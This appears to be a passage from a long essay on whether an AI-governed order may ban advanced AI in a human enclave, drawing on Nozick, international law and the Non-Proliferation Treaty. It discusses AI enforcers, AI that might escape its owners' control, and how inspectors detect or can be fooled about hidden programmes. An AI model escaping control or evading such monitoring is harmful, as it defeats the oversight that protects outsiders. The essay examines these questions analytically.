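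Forethought acknowledges that whoever wrote the nightwatchman's rules could be locking them in for a very long time. Overly broad rules could prevent moral and social progress, and overly narrow ones would leave loopholes. Legitimate authorities could send updates, but rogue actors might then try to change the rules too.

The nightwatchmen could also have a bug. If they were all identical, one flaw could endanger all the colonies at once. Using many designs would avoid this but make it more likely that at least one was flawed. With 10,000 designs, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 63 per cent, the same as in the calculation for independent communities. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the entire future, to be far below one.

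Residents would lose some privacy, though Forethought hopes that nightwatchmen could watch large industrial sites and leave individuals alone. The nightwatchmen might also switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had permanently separated the galaxies, although nobody would then guard against cruelty. Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow rules. Residents who distrust AI would find these guarantees hard to accept, because they would have to rely on an AI or a few experts to check the nightwatchman.

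### Cruelty to digital minds

Distance and defences would not protect victims of cruelty inside an enclave. Bostrom and Shulman worry about digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers. Somebody could create, imprison, torture or kill them inside a single machine without anyone outside noticing. Bostrom and Shulman propose, very tentatively, that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing such minds, including private computers. They compare this to the services that protect children from abuse. An advanced AI could also create beings within its own mind and mistreat them, which they call "mind crime".

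In an earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds would be quick to copy and could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people. If the enclave's data centre ran 10,000 minds at 1,000 times human speed, together they would have ten million years of experience each calendar year, five times as much as the enclave's two million human residents combined. Shulman and Bostrom also think that digital minds might be able to feel worse misery than any human can.

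Banning superintelligence would be a clumsy way to prevent the mistreatment of digital minds, since a mind could suffer without being anywhere near superhuman. Inspection would be more direct. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that examines everything on a private computer, reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories of the search. Its source code could be public so anyone could check how it worked. If an enclave accepted such an inspector, concern for digital minds would give outsiders little reason to stop the enclave from building quite advanced AI.

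KH's rule of non-intervention, by contrast, applies even to mass torture, which some people would say includes factory farming. In practice, the AGI ban would limit how much cruelty could occur under this rule, because it would exclude many of the digital minds that someone might torture. But uploaded humans might still be allowed, and they could presumably suffer as much as anyone. An enclave that wanted both its own AI and complete freedom from inspection would be asking for more than KH proposes.

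Defending non-intervention on this scale requires assuming either that outsiders would do more harm than good or that a community's freedom matters more than its victims do. KH gives some support to the first assumption, since it warns that the mere presence of highly capable AI, even benign AI, could easily break human life. The second is much harder to accept, because although the settlers chose to move to their galaxy, a mind created there to be tortured had no choice and cannot leave.

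People who favour intervention have to assume that digital minds can suffer and that an inspector could recognise their suffering. Bostrom and Shulman believe that consciousness doesn't require a biological brain, but they think it isn't obvious whether current or near-term AIs are conscious to any degree. Observing the enclave from a distance wouldn't help much. Forethought notes that computers running nothing but pleasure would probably look about the same from space as computers running copies of a particular person. The inspector would have to go inside and need a reliable theory of which programs can feel.

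Allowing intervention also requires trusting outsiders to intervene only in the worst cases. Bostrom and Shulman want to put great weight on reducing suffering and to help animals as well as digital minds. Suppose the enclave has dairy farms. A rule against astronomical suffering would allow them, but a rule against all severe suffering might shut them down, even if nobody in the enclave had ever built an AI.

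## By what right could outsiders forbid it?

An AI civilisation strong enough to stop the enclave's engineers would still need a right to do so. The residents moved there because they reject the surrounding order's authority, so it can't simply appeal to its own laws. Robert Nozick dealt with a similar problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that he judged state action by whether it respects individual rights, and accepted only a minimal, "nightwatchman" state. Forethought named its enforcer after this idea. Nozick still thought that the strong may sometimes forbid the weak to take risks, provided they compensate them.

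### Nozick's independents

Nozick imagines people without a government who hire companies to protect them. One company comes to dominate the territory, but a few people, whom he calls independents, refuse to join and go on enforcing their own rights. He says this could have happened in America if settlers hadn't forced Native Americans off their land and some Native Americans had declined to join the settlers' society. An independent might use tea leaves to decide that one of the company's clients is guilty of theft, and then punish the client.

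The company could keep clients and independents apart, leaving holes in its territory like those in Swiss cheese. Nozick doubts this would be enough, because some independents might have devices that can strike across the boundaries. An enclave is like one of these holes, and a superintelligence could be such a device.

He then asks why anyone should forbid a harmful act if the person responsible could compensate the victims afterwards. One reason is fear. A man who hears that someone may break his arm next month and pay him $2,000 will spend the month dreading it. Some injuries are also beyond compensation, and some people can't afford to pay. Two million people couldn't compensate a civilisation for destroying it.

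Risk is a harder case because almost everything people do slightly endangers somebody. Nozick considers a rule under which the acceptable probability of a harm falls as the harm gets worse, but he admits that the natural-rights tradition has no principled way to set the limit. Outsiders who banned the enclave's AI because of a one-in-a-thousand risk would have to explain why they tolerated other risks, and Nozick can't supply that explanation.

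### Getting stronger is not an attack

Nozick also argues that the dominant company may not stop people from joining a rival that could one day overpower it. On the usual view, a country may strike a neighbour that is about to attack, but not one that is merely getting stronger. Nozick argues that probability can't explain the difference. A country may defend itself against a neighbour that spins a roulette wheel with a 2.5 per cent chance of doing as much damage as a war, but it may not attack a neighbour that is only arming, even if the chance of an eventual invasion is the same.

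The two cases differ in whether the harm depends on a further wrong decision. The wheel can cause harm without one, but the arming country would still have to decide to invade. Outsiders may therefore forbid wrong decisions, and dangerous acts that can cause harm without a further decision, but they may not forbid an innocent act just because it would make a later wrong easier. Nozick accepts that this restraint may leave outsiders weaker when the wrong is committed.

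That conflicts directly with Soares's security argument, which concerns what people could build, regardless of how they have decided to use it. It also has different implications for different parts of the ban.

| What the enclave makes | What must still happen before it harms outsiders | May outsiders forbid it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles for its own defence | Residents decide to attack | No |
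| Advanced AI that reliably obeys residents | Residents decide to attack with it | No |
| Advanced AI that might escape control | Residents need do nothing more | Yes, if the risk is high enough |
| Any weapon built for a planned attack | Residents carry out the plan | Yes |

On this view, only the danger of losing control of AI can justify banning it. Outsiders' dislike of having rivals does not justify a ban on AI, and it is a poor reason to ban weapons too.

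An AI that escaped would make its own decisions, so someone could argue that the last wrong decision was the machine's. Nozick discusses only human wrongdoers, but he doesn't think another person's choice always clears whoever set events in motion. Engineers who released an AI they couldn't control would probably still be responsible for the harm it did.

The engineers might reply that they can control the AI. Nozick lets people resist an unfamiliar system of justice until they have enough information to see that it is fair and reliable. If the same principle applies to AI, the engineers would have to publish their evidence, and the order would have to examine it honestly and couldn't withhold approval forever.

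### What the order would owe

Nozick's example of a fair prohibition is barring a man with epilepsy from driving, even though he might drive all his life without hurting anybody. Other people may keep him off the road to protect themselves, but in a society that depends on cars this puts him at a serious disadvantage. Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who forbid a merely risky activity for their own safety must compensate those whom the prohibition disadvantages.

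The payment covers only the disadvantage, measured against what people can normally do. If the driver needs $6,000 a year for taxis and would have spent $4,000 on a car, the others owe him $2,000. They don't have to make him as happy as driving would have. They also owe nothing to someone who wants to play Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who loses his most profitable process because it is dangerous but who can earn a living in other ways.

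The ban would deprive the enclave of two million of some of the practical benefits of AI. Suppose the half million residents who want AI could lease outside systems for $5 billion a year, but would have spent $3 billion a year on their own. The order would owe them the difference of $2 billion a year. The ban wouldn't disadvantage the other million and a half in this respect, because they would have refused the technology anyway. In the earlier example, tolerating the enclave's AI cost the order the equivalent of $10 billion a year, so it could easily pay the compensation. Nozick thinks people who demand safety shouldn't impose a prohibition if they gain too little from it to pay that compensation.

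The ban would also limit the residents' ability to defend themselves. Nozick's company stops independents from protecting themselves, so it has to protect them against its own clients, and it may have to do so at a loss if they are poor. The order would likewise have to defend the enclave against anyone under its authority. But Nozick doesn't protect the independents from the company itself, so a similar arrangement would leave the enclave unprotected from the order, the neighbour it has most reason to fear.

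The engineers came for AI under the residents' own control, and no payment could replace that. Nozick faces a similar problem with preventive detention, the imprisonment of people who seem dangerous but have committed no crime. He suggests that the public would have to provide something like a fenced resort, which would be more than pleasant enough if outsiders tried to get themselves sent there. An enclave with a long waiting list would pass that test, but the people waiting might be those who never wanted to build AI, so the list might not show that the engineers had been adequately compensated.

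Nozick's principle also protects the order from extortion. If a man plans an ugly building only so that his neighbours will pay him to drop it, Nozick thinks he can charge them nothing, because he gives up nothing by dropping it. Engineers who started an AI project only to be bought off could likewise charge nothing for stopping.

### Objections to the principle

Nozick raises an obvious objection to his own view. If outsiders have a right to forbid something, they needn't pay, and if they have no right, they shouldn't forbid it. He replies that they may have the right only on condition that they pay. This reply is coherent, but he doesn't derive it from anything deeper, and he admits to leaving the principle "somewhat fuzzy".

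It is least clear about which activities count as normal. Russian roulette is also a way of having fun, and running a dangerous factory is also a way of earning a living. Training a superintelligence is an extremely dangerous experiment, but in a world run by AIs it might also be the ordinary way to get medicine and defence. If nobody outside the enclave has their own superintelligence either, the order could argue that the enclave has lost nothing that people normally have.

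Anarchists reject an earlier step in the argument. Eric Mack reports that in the late 1960s the economist Murray Rothbard told Nozick that even a minimal state has to violate the rights it is supposed to protect. In *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, republished by Mises Daily, Rothbard adds that nothing could compensate a fervent anarchist for the distress of having a state imposed on him. Some of the enclave's founders would feel that way about the ban, and an offer of leased AI doctors might insult them. But other people would be entitled to keep a dangerous driver off the road even if he detested taxis on principle.

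*Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia* raises the separate objection that Nozick never explains why the company's responsibility for people should depend on how close they are, since clients and independents could come into conflict at any distance. For the enclave, the natural answer is that the duty to compensate comes from imposing the ban, so the order would owe compensation wherever it sent an enforcer.

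### Is building AI a spillover?

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) describes a simpler division of authority. In it, a wizard offers free ships to like-minded groups who want to settle newly discovered islands. Each community chooses its own way of life, and may have an absolute monarch or ban open boxes of doughnuts at work. A common government, UniGov, forbids the communities to make war on one another and stops harmful spillovers, by force if necessary. It also blocks unwanted media from other islands, teaches every child about the alternatives and gives a free ticket to anyone who wants to leave. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, by unifixion, describes UniGov's job more narrowly, as protecting this right to leave.

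UniGov does not disarm the communities, which all contribute to a common military whose only task is to stop invasions. If the surrounding order copied this arrangement, it could promise to defeat an attack by the enclave, but it couldn't object to the coast guard buying missiles.

AI is a less clear case because a model in training may not affect anyone outside the data centre. Alexander's example of a spillover is carbon emissions that warm the other islands. UniGov stops these before the islands flood, but the carbon leaves the community as soon as someone emits it.

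Alexander distinguishes a strict principle of harm, which covers only violence and theft, from a loose one that also covers indirect harms such as the effect of tobacco advertising. Building AI does not violate the strict principle until the AI attacks or steals, though it could easily violate the loose one. Alexander warns that loose principles restart old fights over how other people live, because somebody can always argue that a neighbour's habits will eventually do damage. The order could use the same reasoning to close the enclave's schools, on the grounds that children who learn to value human rule may grow up to fight for it.

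A possible compromise is to treat the risk itself as the spillover and charge the enclave for it. Nozick discusses a scheme in which people pay everyone they endanger, whether or not any harm follows. With the earlier figures, the enclave's AI would expose the order to an expected loss equivalent to $10 billion a year. That is about a seventh of the income of an enclave as rich as Slovenia, which would be roughly $70 billion. The charge would be a heavy burden, but a determined enclave could pay it. If the chance of a dangerous rival were one in ten million instead of one in a thousand, the charge would be only $1 million.

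Whoever estimated the probability would therefore decide whether the enclave could afford to build. But the approach gives a reasonable answer about AI that has not yet harmed anyone. If the AI has a serious chance of escaping, the risk it imposes on outsiders without their consent is already a spillover. Having an AI that its owners can reliably control is more like owning a cannon without firing it, which is not in itself a spillover.

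### What the law allows

Governments wrote international law for states run by people, and AI successors might not keep it. If they did, its rules on armaments would favour the enclave, provided the enclave was a state.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, considered American support for the contras, an armed movement fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had complained that Nicaragua's militarisation was excessive and proved its aggressive intent. The court declined to assess the complaint, because international law contains no limits on a sovereign state's armaments except those the state accepts, "by treaty or otherwise", and it said this applied to all states without exception. It also found that force was not the proper way to ensure respect for human rights in Nicaragua. That finding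 would make it harder for an order to justify raiding the enclave to protect digital minds.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's inherent right to defend itself if an armed attack occurs, until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Many lawyers, but not all, think a state may also act against an imminent attack. Training a model is not an armed attack, and it would rarely be evidence of an imminent one. Outsiders who bombed an enclave's data centre because of what its engineers might build would therefore have a weak claim to self-defence, and the enclave would have a much stronger claim if it responded with force.

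The hardest case is one in which a state's survival is in danger. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* reports that the judges found the use of nuclear weapons generally unlawful. But they could not decide whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's "very survival" was at stake. They split seven to seven, and the president cast the deciding vote. An enclave could argue that it too needs a weapon of last resort, but outsiders could argue the same for themselves. The opinion gives limited support to either side, since it is advisory and concerns the threat or use of a weapon rather than its development. The full opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), also affirms a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith, so it hardly treats existing arsenals as a permanent privilege.

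An enclave without statehood would have a much weaker claim. The closest model may be the UN General Assembly's 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which isn't binding in itself. Article 3 recognises a right to self-determination, and Article 4 a right to self-government in "internal and local affairs". Article 30 restricts outside military activity on indigenous lands, but no article gives a people the right to an army. Article 46 protects the territorial integrity of existing states.

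The enclave's residents aren't an indigenous people in the usual sense, though some might come to see themselves that way. If they had only this kind of autonomy, they could run their own schools and hospitals, but the order could plausibly deny that a superintelligence able to act across the border was an internal affair. The order could thus avoid the Nicaragua rule by never recognising the enclave as a state. Founders who cared about the right to build would have to settle their legal status first.

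### One rule for the strong

Outsiders would be forbidding the enclave to have advanced AI while keeping it themselves. States without nuclear weapons make the same complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Nozick's dominant company gets no special rights from its strength. It has only the rights its clients already had, and independents have those rights too. The company and an independent may each resist the other's unreliable methods, but the independent is too weak to succeed. Nozick compares the company to a popular restaurant, which has a right to serve the people who choose it but no right to be chosen.

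The enclave would therefore have the same claim against the order as the order has against it. If the order trained a new superintelligence that might escape control, the enclave's residents would be among those at risk, and they could demand that the order stop or show them why the system was safe. An order that forbade the enclave's dangerous projects while continuing its own would be enforcing its own interests, even if it cited a principle.

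The order could reply that a second superintelligence adds danger no matter who builds it. That is a good reason to allow only one, and shutting down the existing one might also be dangerous. The order could also point to its AI's long record of safe behaviour, but the residents would need to be able to check that record themselves. Nozick observes that people are surer of their own peaceful intentions than of anyone else's, so each side has a reason to disarm the other but no reason to submit.

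Proving that the order was hypocritical wouldn't give the engineers permission to build. If both sides' projects are reckless, the consistent remedy is to stop both. The double standard is harder to defend for weapons. If the enclave's missiles are too dangerous to leave in peaceful hands, so are the order's, and the order presumably has far more.

### Signing when the alternative is no enclave

A ban that the enclave accepts by treaty needs much less justification. Nozick thinks people may consent to almost anything that affects only themselves, and the Nicaragua judgment allows states to limit their own arms. A treaty could therefore forbid missiles and well-controlled AI, which, on Nozick's view, the order would have no right to ban by itself. The treaty could also require the order, for instance, to make payments or to let a court decide whether it had broken its promises.

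The founders might sign only because they would otherwise get no territory. Nozick's discussion of protection rackets offers a way to judge such an agreement. Someone who pays a racketeer to leave him alone gets nothing he wouldn't have had if the racketeer didn't exist. If the order seized a coast where people already lived, then offered it back to them on condition that they disarmed, the agreement would look very like a racket. If the order instead offered a galaxy that humans could never have reached unaided, it would look more like a conditional gift. Even then, someone who agrees with KH that every living person has a claim to a share of the reachable universe could say that the order was returning only a small part of what it had taken.

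The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has a narrower rule on pressure. It voids a treaty that one side obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter's principles. Some governments wanted to include economic and political pressure, but the conference that adopted the convention condemned these only in a separate declaration. A treaty might therefore be valid if an order had simply declined to give away land, but it would be void if the order had threatened to drive people from their homes.

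The founders' signatures would be real evidence that they preferred the enclave with the ban if people who refused could live decently under the surrounding order. If refusing meant death, the signatures would show only that the founders wanted to live. The order would then have to justify the ban by the risk alone, and compensate for it as if nobody had signed.

A treaty would also bind people who never agreed to it. The million and a half residents who don't want AI could outvote the half million who do, and in law their government's signature would bind the whole state. Nozick denies that a group has any rights beyond those its members bring to it, so on his view the majority couldn't sign away the engineers' freedom. The founders couldn't sign for their children either. Alexander's remedy is the free ticket out, but a young engineer who used it would arrive in a world full of superintelligence,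 none of which she controlled. She might also stay for reasons unrelated to the ban. Alexander notes that hardly any of the Americans who threaten to move to Canada go, because they have property, jobs, friends and family where they are.

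## What did the nuclear bargain take from states without the bomb, and what did it give them?

The closest precedent for a treaty between the enclave and its neighbour is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and nearly every other country has agreed never to acquire them. Almost all of these countries have stayed in the treaty, though many complain about its terms. Iran is now debating whether to leave, after two nuclear-armed states bombed facilities that it had placed under international inspection.

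### The terms

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done so. Any other country can join only as a state without nuclear weapons.

Article II commits the states without the bomb not to make nuclear weapons or accept them from anybody. Article III also requires them to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, on all their peaceful nuclear material. The treaty doesn't require this of the five nuclear-weapon states, although they have volunteered some of their sites.

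In exchange, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge. Article III requires that inspections not hamper a country's economic or technological development. Article V promised states without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers then hoped to use for digging canals. The nuclear-armed states would supply the devices as cheaply as possible and charge nothing for research. Nobody used this service, but it resembles the idea of leasing AI doctors to an enclave that is not allowed to build them.

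Article VI requires every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The unarmed states had to give up the bomb as soon as they joined, but the armed states' main duty has no deadline. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave the unarmed majority some leverage, but in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. Each of the five armed states can also veto any amendment.

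A member may leave under Article X if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice and explain what those events are, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

### Counting kilograms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, carries out the inspections. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the records against what they can count and measure. They also use seals, cameras and samples. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists ways to fool inspectors, such as replacing real fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another plant until they have gone.

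Like Soares, the agency looks at capability, working out how a state could obtain material for a bomb without judging whether the state intends to. It measures material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each type of material into metal parts for a bomb.

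| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| Either one in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

These times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, so inspectors who rely on them are planning for a state that is well prepared to cheat. The quantities are less cautious. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes a proposal to divide the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight, to roughly 1 kg and 3 kg. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore (2025),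 in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that adopting 4 kg would require the agency to inspect about twice as often, and that it is chronically short of money. The official number therefore partly reflects what governments will pay for. An AI civilisation could have far more inspectors, but it would still have to decide how small a violation was worth looking for.

Accurate accounts of declared material do not reveal a programme that a state has hidden entirely. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) notes that the aftermath of the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret bomb project, drew attention to the limits of the safeguards system. The IAEA then began to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted a model for an additional agreement that gives inspectors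 wider access in states that choose to sign it.

### From a year to a week

Breakout time is how long a party needs, after deciding to cheat, to complete the forbidden thing. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, officials have usually measured Iran's breakout time as the time needed to accumulate enough enriched uranium gas for one bomb, after which the country would still have to design and build the weapon.

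Negotiators used this idea in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024) reports that the deal limited Iran to 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 per cent. That amount contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, roughly a tenth of a significant quantity. Under this cap and the deal's limits on enrichment equipment, Iran would have needed at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then stopped observing much of it. By March 2022 the American estimate of that time had fallen to as little as one week.

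Jon Wolfsthal, a former official in the Obama administration, explained that the year was supposed to give other countries time to respond. Breakout time therefore has to be longer than it takes to detect cheating and then stop it. Governments are slow to stop it because they have to agree on the evidence, try diplomacy and perhaps prepare for war.

A civilisation of superintelligences might respond much more quickly. If it could notice a forbidden training run within two days and shut it down in one more, a breakout time of a week would leave four days to spare, so it could let the enclave keep more advanced technology than a slower neighbour would. This would work only if the enclave had no hidden data centre. The Congressional Research Service makes a similar point about Iran. American officials thought Iran was more likely to make bomb material at secret sites than at declared ones, so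 breakout time at the declared sites didn't accurately measure what the country could do.

### Nine armed states

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the record impressive by historical standards. Many more states have started or seriously considered a weapons programme and then stopped, including Sweden, Switzerland, Brazil, Argentina and South Korea. South Africa built several bombs and later dismantled them.

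The treaty may not be the only reason states have stayed unarmed. Political scientist Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) offers three explanations for why states seek the bomb, based on security threats, domestic politics and norms about what a respectable modern state does. Even without a treaty, a country might stay unarmed because it has no dangerous enemy, has no faction pushing for the bomb, or sees the bomb as shameful. American protection and pressure also helped restrain several allies.

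Countries that never wanted the bomb are the most likely to sign the treaty, which makes it look more effective than it is. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu try to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still find that members are less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their study is good evidence that the treaty has some effect, although no statistical correction can fully account for what governments privately wanted.

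The invented enclave has both kinds of signatory. Most of its residents never wanted advanced AI and would probably keep the promise without inspectors. The treaty's success with countries that never wanted the bomb is a poor guide to how a similar treaty would work on the engineers.

### India's complaint

Soon after India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, published the best-known case against the treaty, *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. Singh (1998) complains that the armed states showed no sign of moving decisively towards disarmament. He says India had always wanted either universal disarmament or equal security for all, and the treaty offered neither. It legitimized the bomb for five powers, while those powers told other states that it was evil. India also lay between Pakistan and a rising China, and Singh asks why nuclear deterrence wouldn't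 work there if it works in the West.

The treaty's five nuclear-armed states find it hard to explain why they may have the bomb and others may not. If their weapons keep the peace, they need a reason to deny them to others, and if the weapons are too dangerous to have, they should be getting rid of their own. India also could not join the treaty as an equal. It first tested a device in 1974, seven years after the cut-off date for nuclear status, so joining would have meant disarming next to a nuclear-armed China.

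Indian officials had called the system "apartheid" since the late 1960s, long before the tests, according to George Perkovich in the Nautilus Institute's *Think Again*. He says one can see the political force of the charge of racism without accepting it, and he expects no nuclear-armed state to give up its weapons without equity. Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, finds that much of the developing world sees the system's problems as overwhelmingly about fairness.

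Some of India's neighbours and critics doubted its sincerity. An article in Himal Southasian, a regional magazine, argued that the tests had nothing to do with principle, because India was safer in 1998 than a decade earlier and its own stated doctrine called deterrence "abhorrent". The article may well be right about India's motives, but India's complaint could still be sound.

The usual reply is that the unarmed states benefit from one another's restraint. The treaty's preamble gives this as its purpose, stating that the spread of nuclear weapons would seriously increase the danger of nuclear war. Graham and Shaw (1998) write that this belief contributed to the decision to make the treaty permanent in 1995. Thomas Graham led the American effort to win that decision, so he isn't neutral, but the belief is reasonable. Nine armed states form 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war, while 25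 would form 300. Many of those pairs would never quarrel, but a small, unarmed country near one that did could suffer terribly. India soon had its own example of the danger, because Pakistan carried out nuclear tests less than three weeks after India did.

The reply gives a good reason to keep the number of armed states small, but it doesn't explain why those five should be the armed ones or why they should stay armed forever. That is why Article VI matters so much to the states without the bomb.

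How well the reply works for enclaves depends on how many there are. If there were fifty, each would be safer because the other 49 had promised not to build a superintelligence that might escape. A lone enclave would get no such benefit. Its restraint would protect its own residents from an accident, but would otherwise mainly benefit the surrounding order.

### Iran and the 2026 conference

Iran has been in the treaty as a state without nuclear weapons since 1970. In June 2025 the IAEA estimated Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kg, a figure that EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) repeats. If all of it was enriched to 60 per cent, the highest level Iran was producing, the stock held about 10.5 significant quantities. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement.

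On 12 June 2025 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Over 12 days Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. The inspectors still don't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

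Iran has not let IAEA inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, and a second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought further strikes on nuclear sites. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that in the most recent quarter inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and complained that the agency had lost track of the uranium for a year and a half. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, insists access is "Iran's legal obligation".

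Defenders of the attacks can point out that Iran had produced uranium close to weapons grade while under inspection, and that the bombs wrecked the plants that could have enriched it further. Iran can reply that accepting inspectors didn't protect it from two countries that already had the bomb. The strikes also ended the best source of information about the uranium. A surrounding order that bombed the enclave's data centre might likewise destroy the computers but lose track of the engineers.

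The treaty's members hold a review conference about every five years, and the one in New York in April and May 2026 was the third in a row to end without agreement. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities.

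The five recognised powers disagreed about much at the conference, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Kimball (2026) argues in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that none of them can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February, leaving the two countries without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. No nuclear-armed states are negotiating new limits.

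The treaty is still in force. In *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), Ankit Panda calls it "not broken, but bent", since its members still treat it as the main support of the nuclear order. The next review conference is due in 2031.

Iran might have left the treaty by then. *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (John, 2026) reports that members of its parliament proposed a bill to leave in September 2026, and that many argued staying would bring "nothing but losses". Vetogate's Arabic report on the bill, *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), also quotes a member of the national security committee, who said that Iran would not withdraw, on guidance from higher officials. He thought a country should leave only once it had a bomb, and warned that even debating the matter could do harm. In mid-November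 another senior member was still calling withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV.

His colleague's advice shows why withdrawing under Article X can be dangerous. A state that announces its departure before it has a weapon gives its enemies three months' notice and a reason to attack. Withdrawal is therefore safest for states that have already cheated or have powerful allies.

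### What an enclave would lack

Several of the treaty's terms would suit an enclave fairly well. Article IV could become a right to ordinary AI for hospitals and power grids, and the rule against hampering development could stop inspectors from shutting down a laboratory just because it was inconvenient to monitor. Inspectors could also monitor what the engineers were able to build without policing their opinions.

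States without the bomb have other advantages that no treaty could give the enclave. Many have a nuclear-armed ally. Japan and Germany, for example, have lived under American protection for decades. The enclave's only powerful neighbour would be the one that had disarmed it, unless the AIs outside had split into rival blocs. A state without the bomb can also play the great powers against one another, or at least sell its goods and its vote to whichever treats it better.

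Industrial capacity can also give a state leverage. Japan has advanced nuclear industries and could probably build a bomb fairly quickly if the treaty collapsed, which gives other states a reason to keep it satisfied. The enclave's engineers might have similar leverage in the first few years. But their skills would fade if they couldn't practise them, and the AIs outside would presumably keep improving, so the enclave might have little left to bargain with by the second generation.

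The IAEA answers to a board of 35 countries, most of them without nuclear weapons. An enclave's inspectors would probably come from the surrounding order, which would then decide whether the residents had cheated and what to do about it. In *Nuclear Collisions*, Steven Miller stresses that international legal regimes depend on states agreeing to both the limits and the audits. The enclave's founders could insist on a mixed panel before they signed, but they would struggle to find anyone independent to sit on it.

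Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no realistic equivalent for the enclaves. An AI civilisation could hardly promise to negotiate away its own superintelligence, and if it did, the residents would have no more power to enforce that promise than states without the bomb have had to enforce Article VI against the five nuclear-weapon states. The residents might do better to ask for things they could check every year, such as payments, medicines or a court's right to review inspections.

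A right to leave would also be difficult to arrange. An order that fears an enclave's engineers is unlikely to let them start building advanced AI after three months' notice. It might agree that giving notice would start new negotiations while the ban stayed in force. Iran, by contrast, would still be a state with an army and 90 million people after leaving the nuclear treaty.

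## Have communities governed themselves while forbidden to arm?

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons still keep their armies. The ban could go further and leave the enclave with only its police and coast guard. A few communities have governed themselves under such limits, with very mixed results.

Demilitarisation restricts what a territory may hold in peacetime, usually by forbidding forts, bases and troops. Neutralisation applies in wartime and forbids anyone to attack the territory or fight from it. A defence veto lets another state that controls the territory's defence block whatever it considers incompatible with that control. The Northern Voices' *170 Years Without a Garrison* (2026) distinguishes demilitarisation and neutralisation from neutrality, which is a policy a state adopts for itself. The Åland Islands, for example, are demilitarised and neutralised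 but belong to Finland, which joined NATO in 2023.

### Åland

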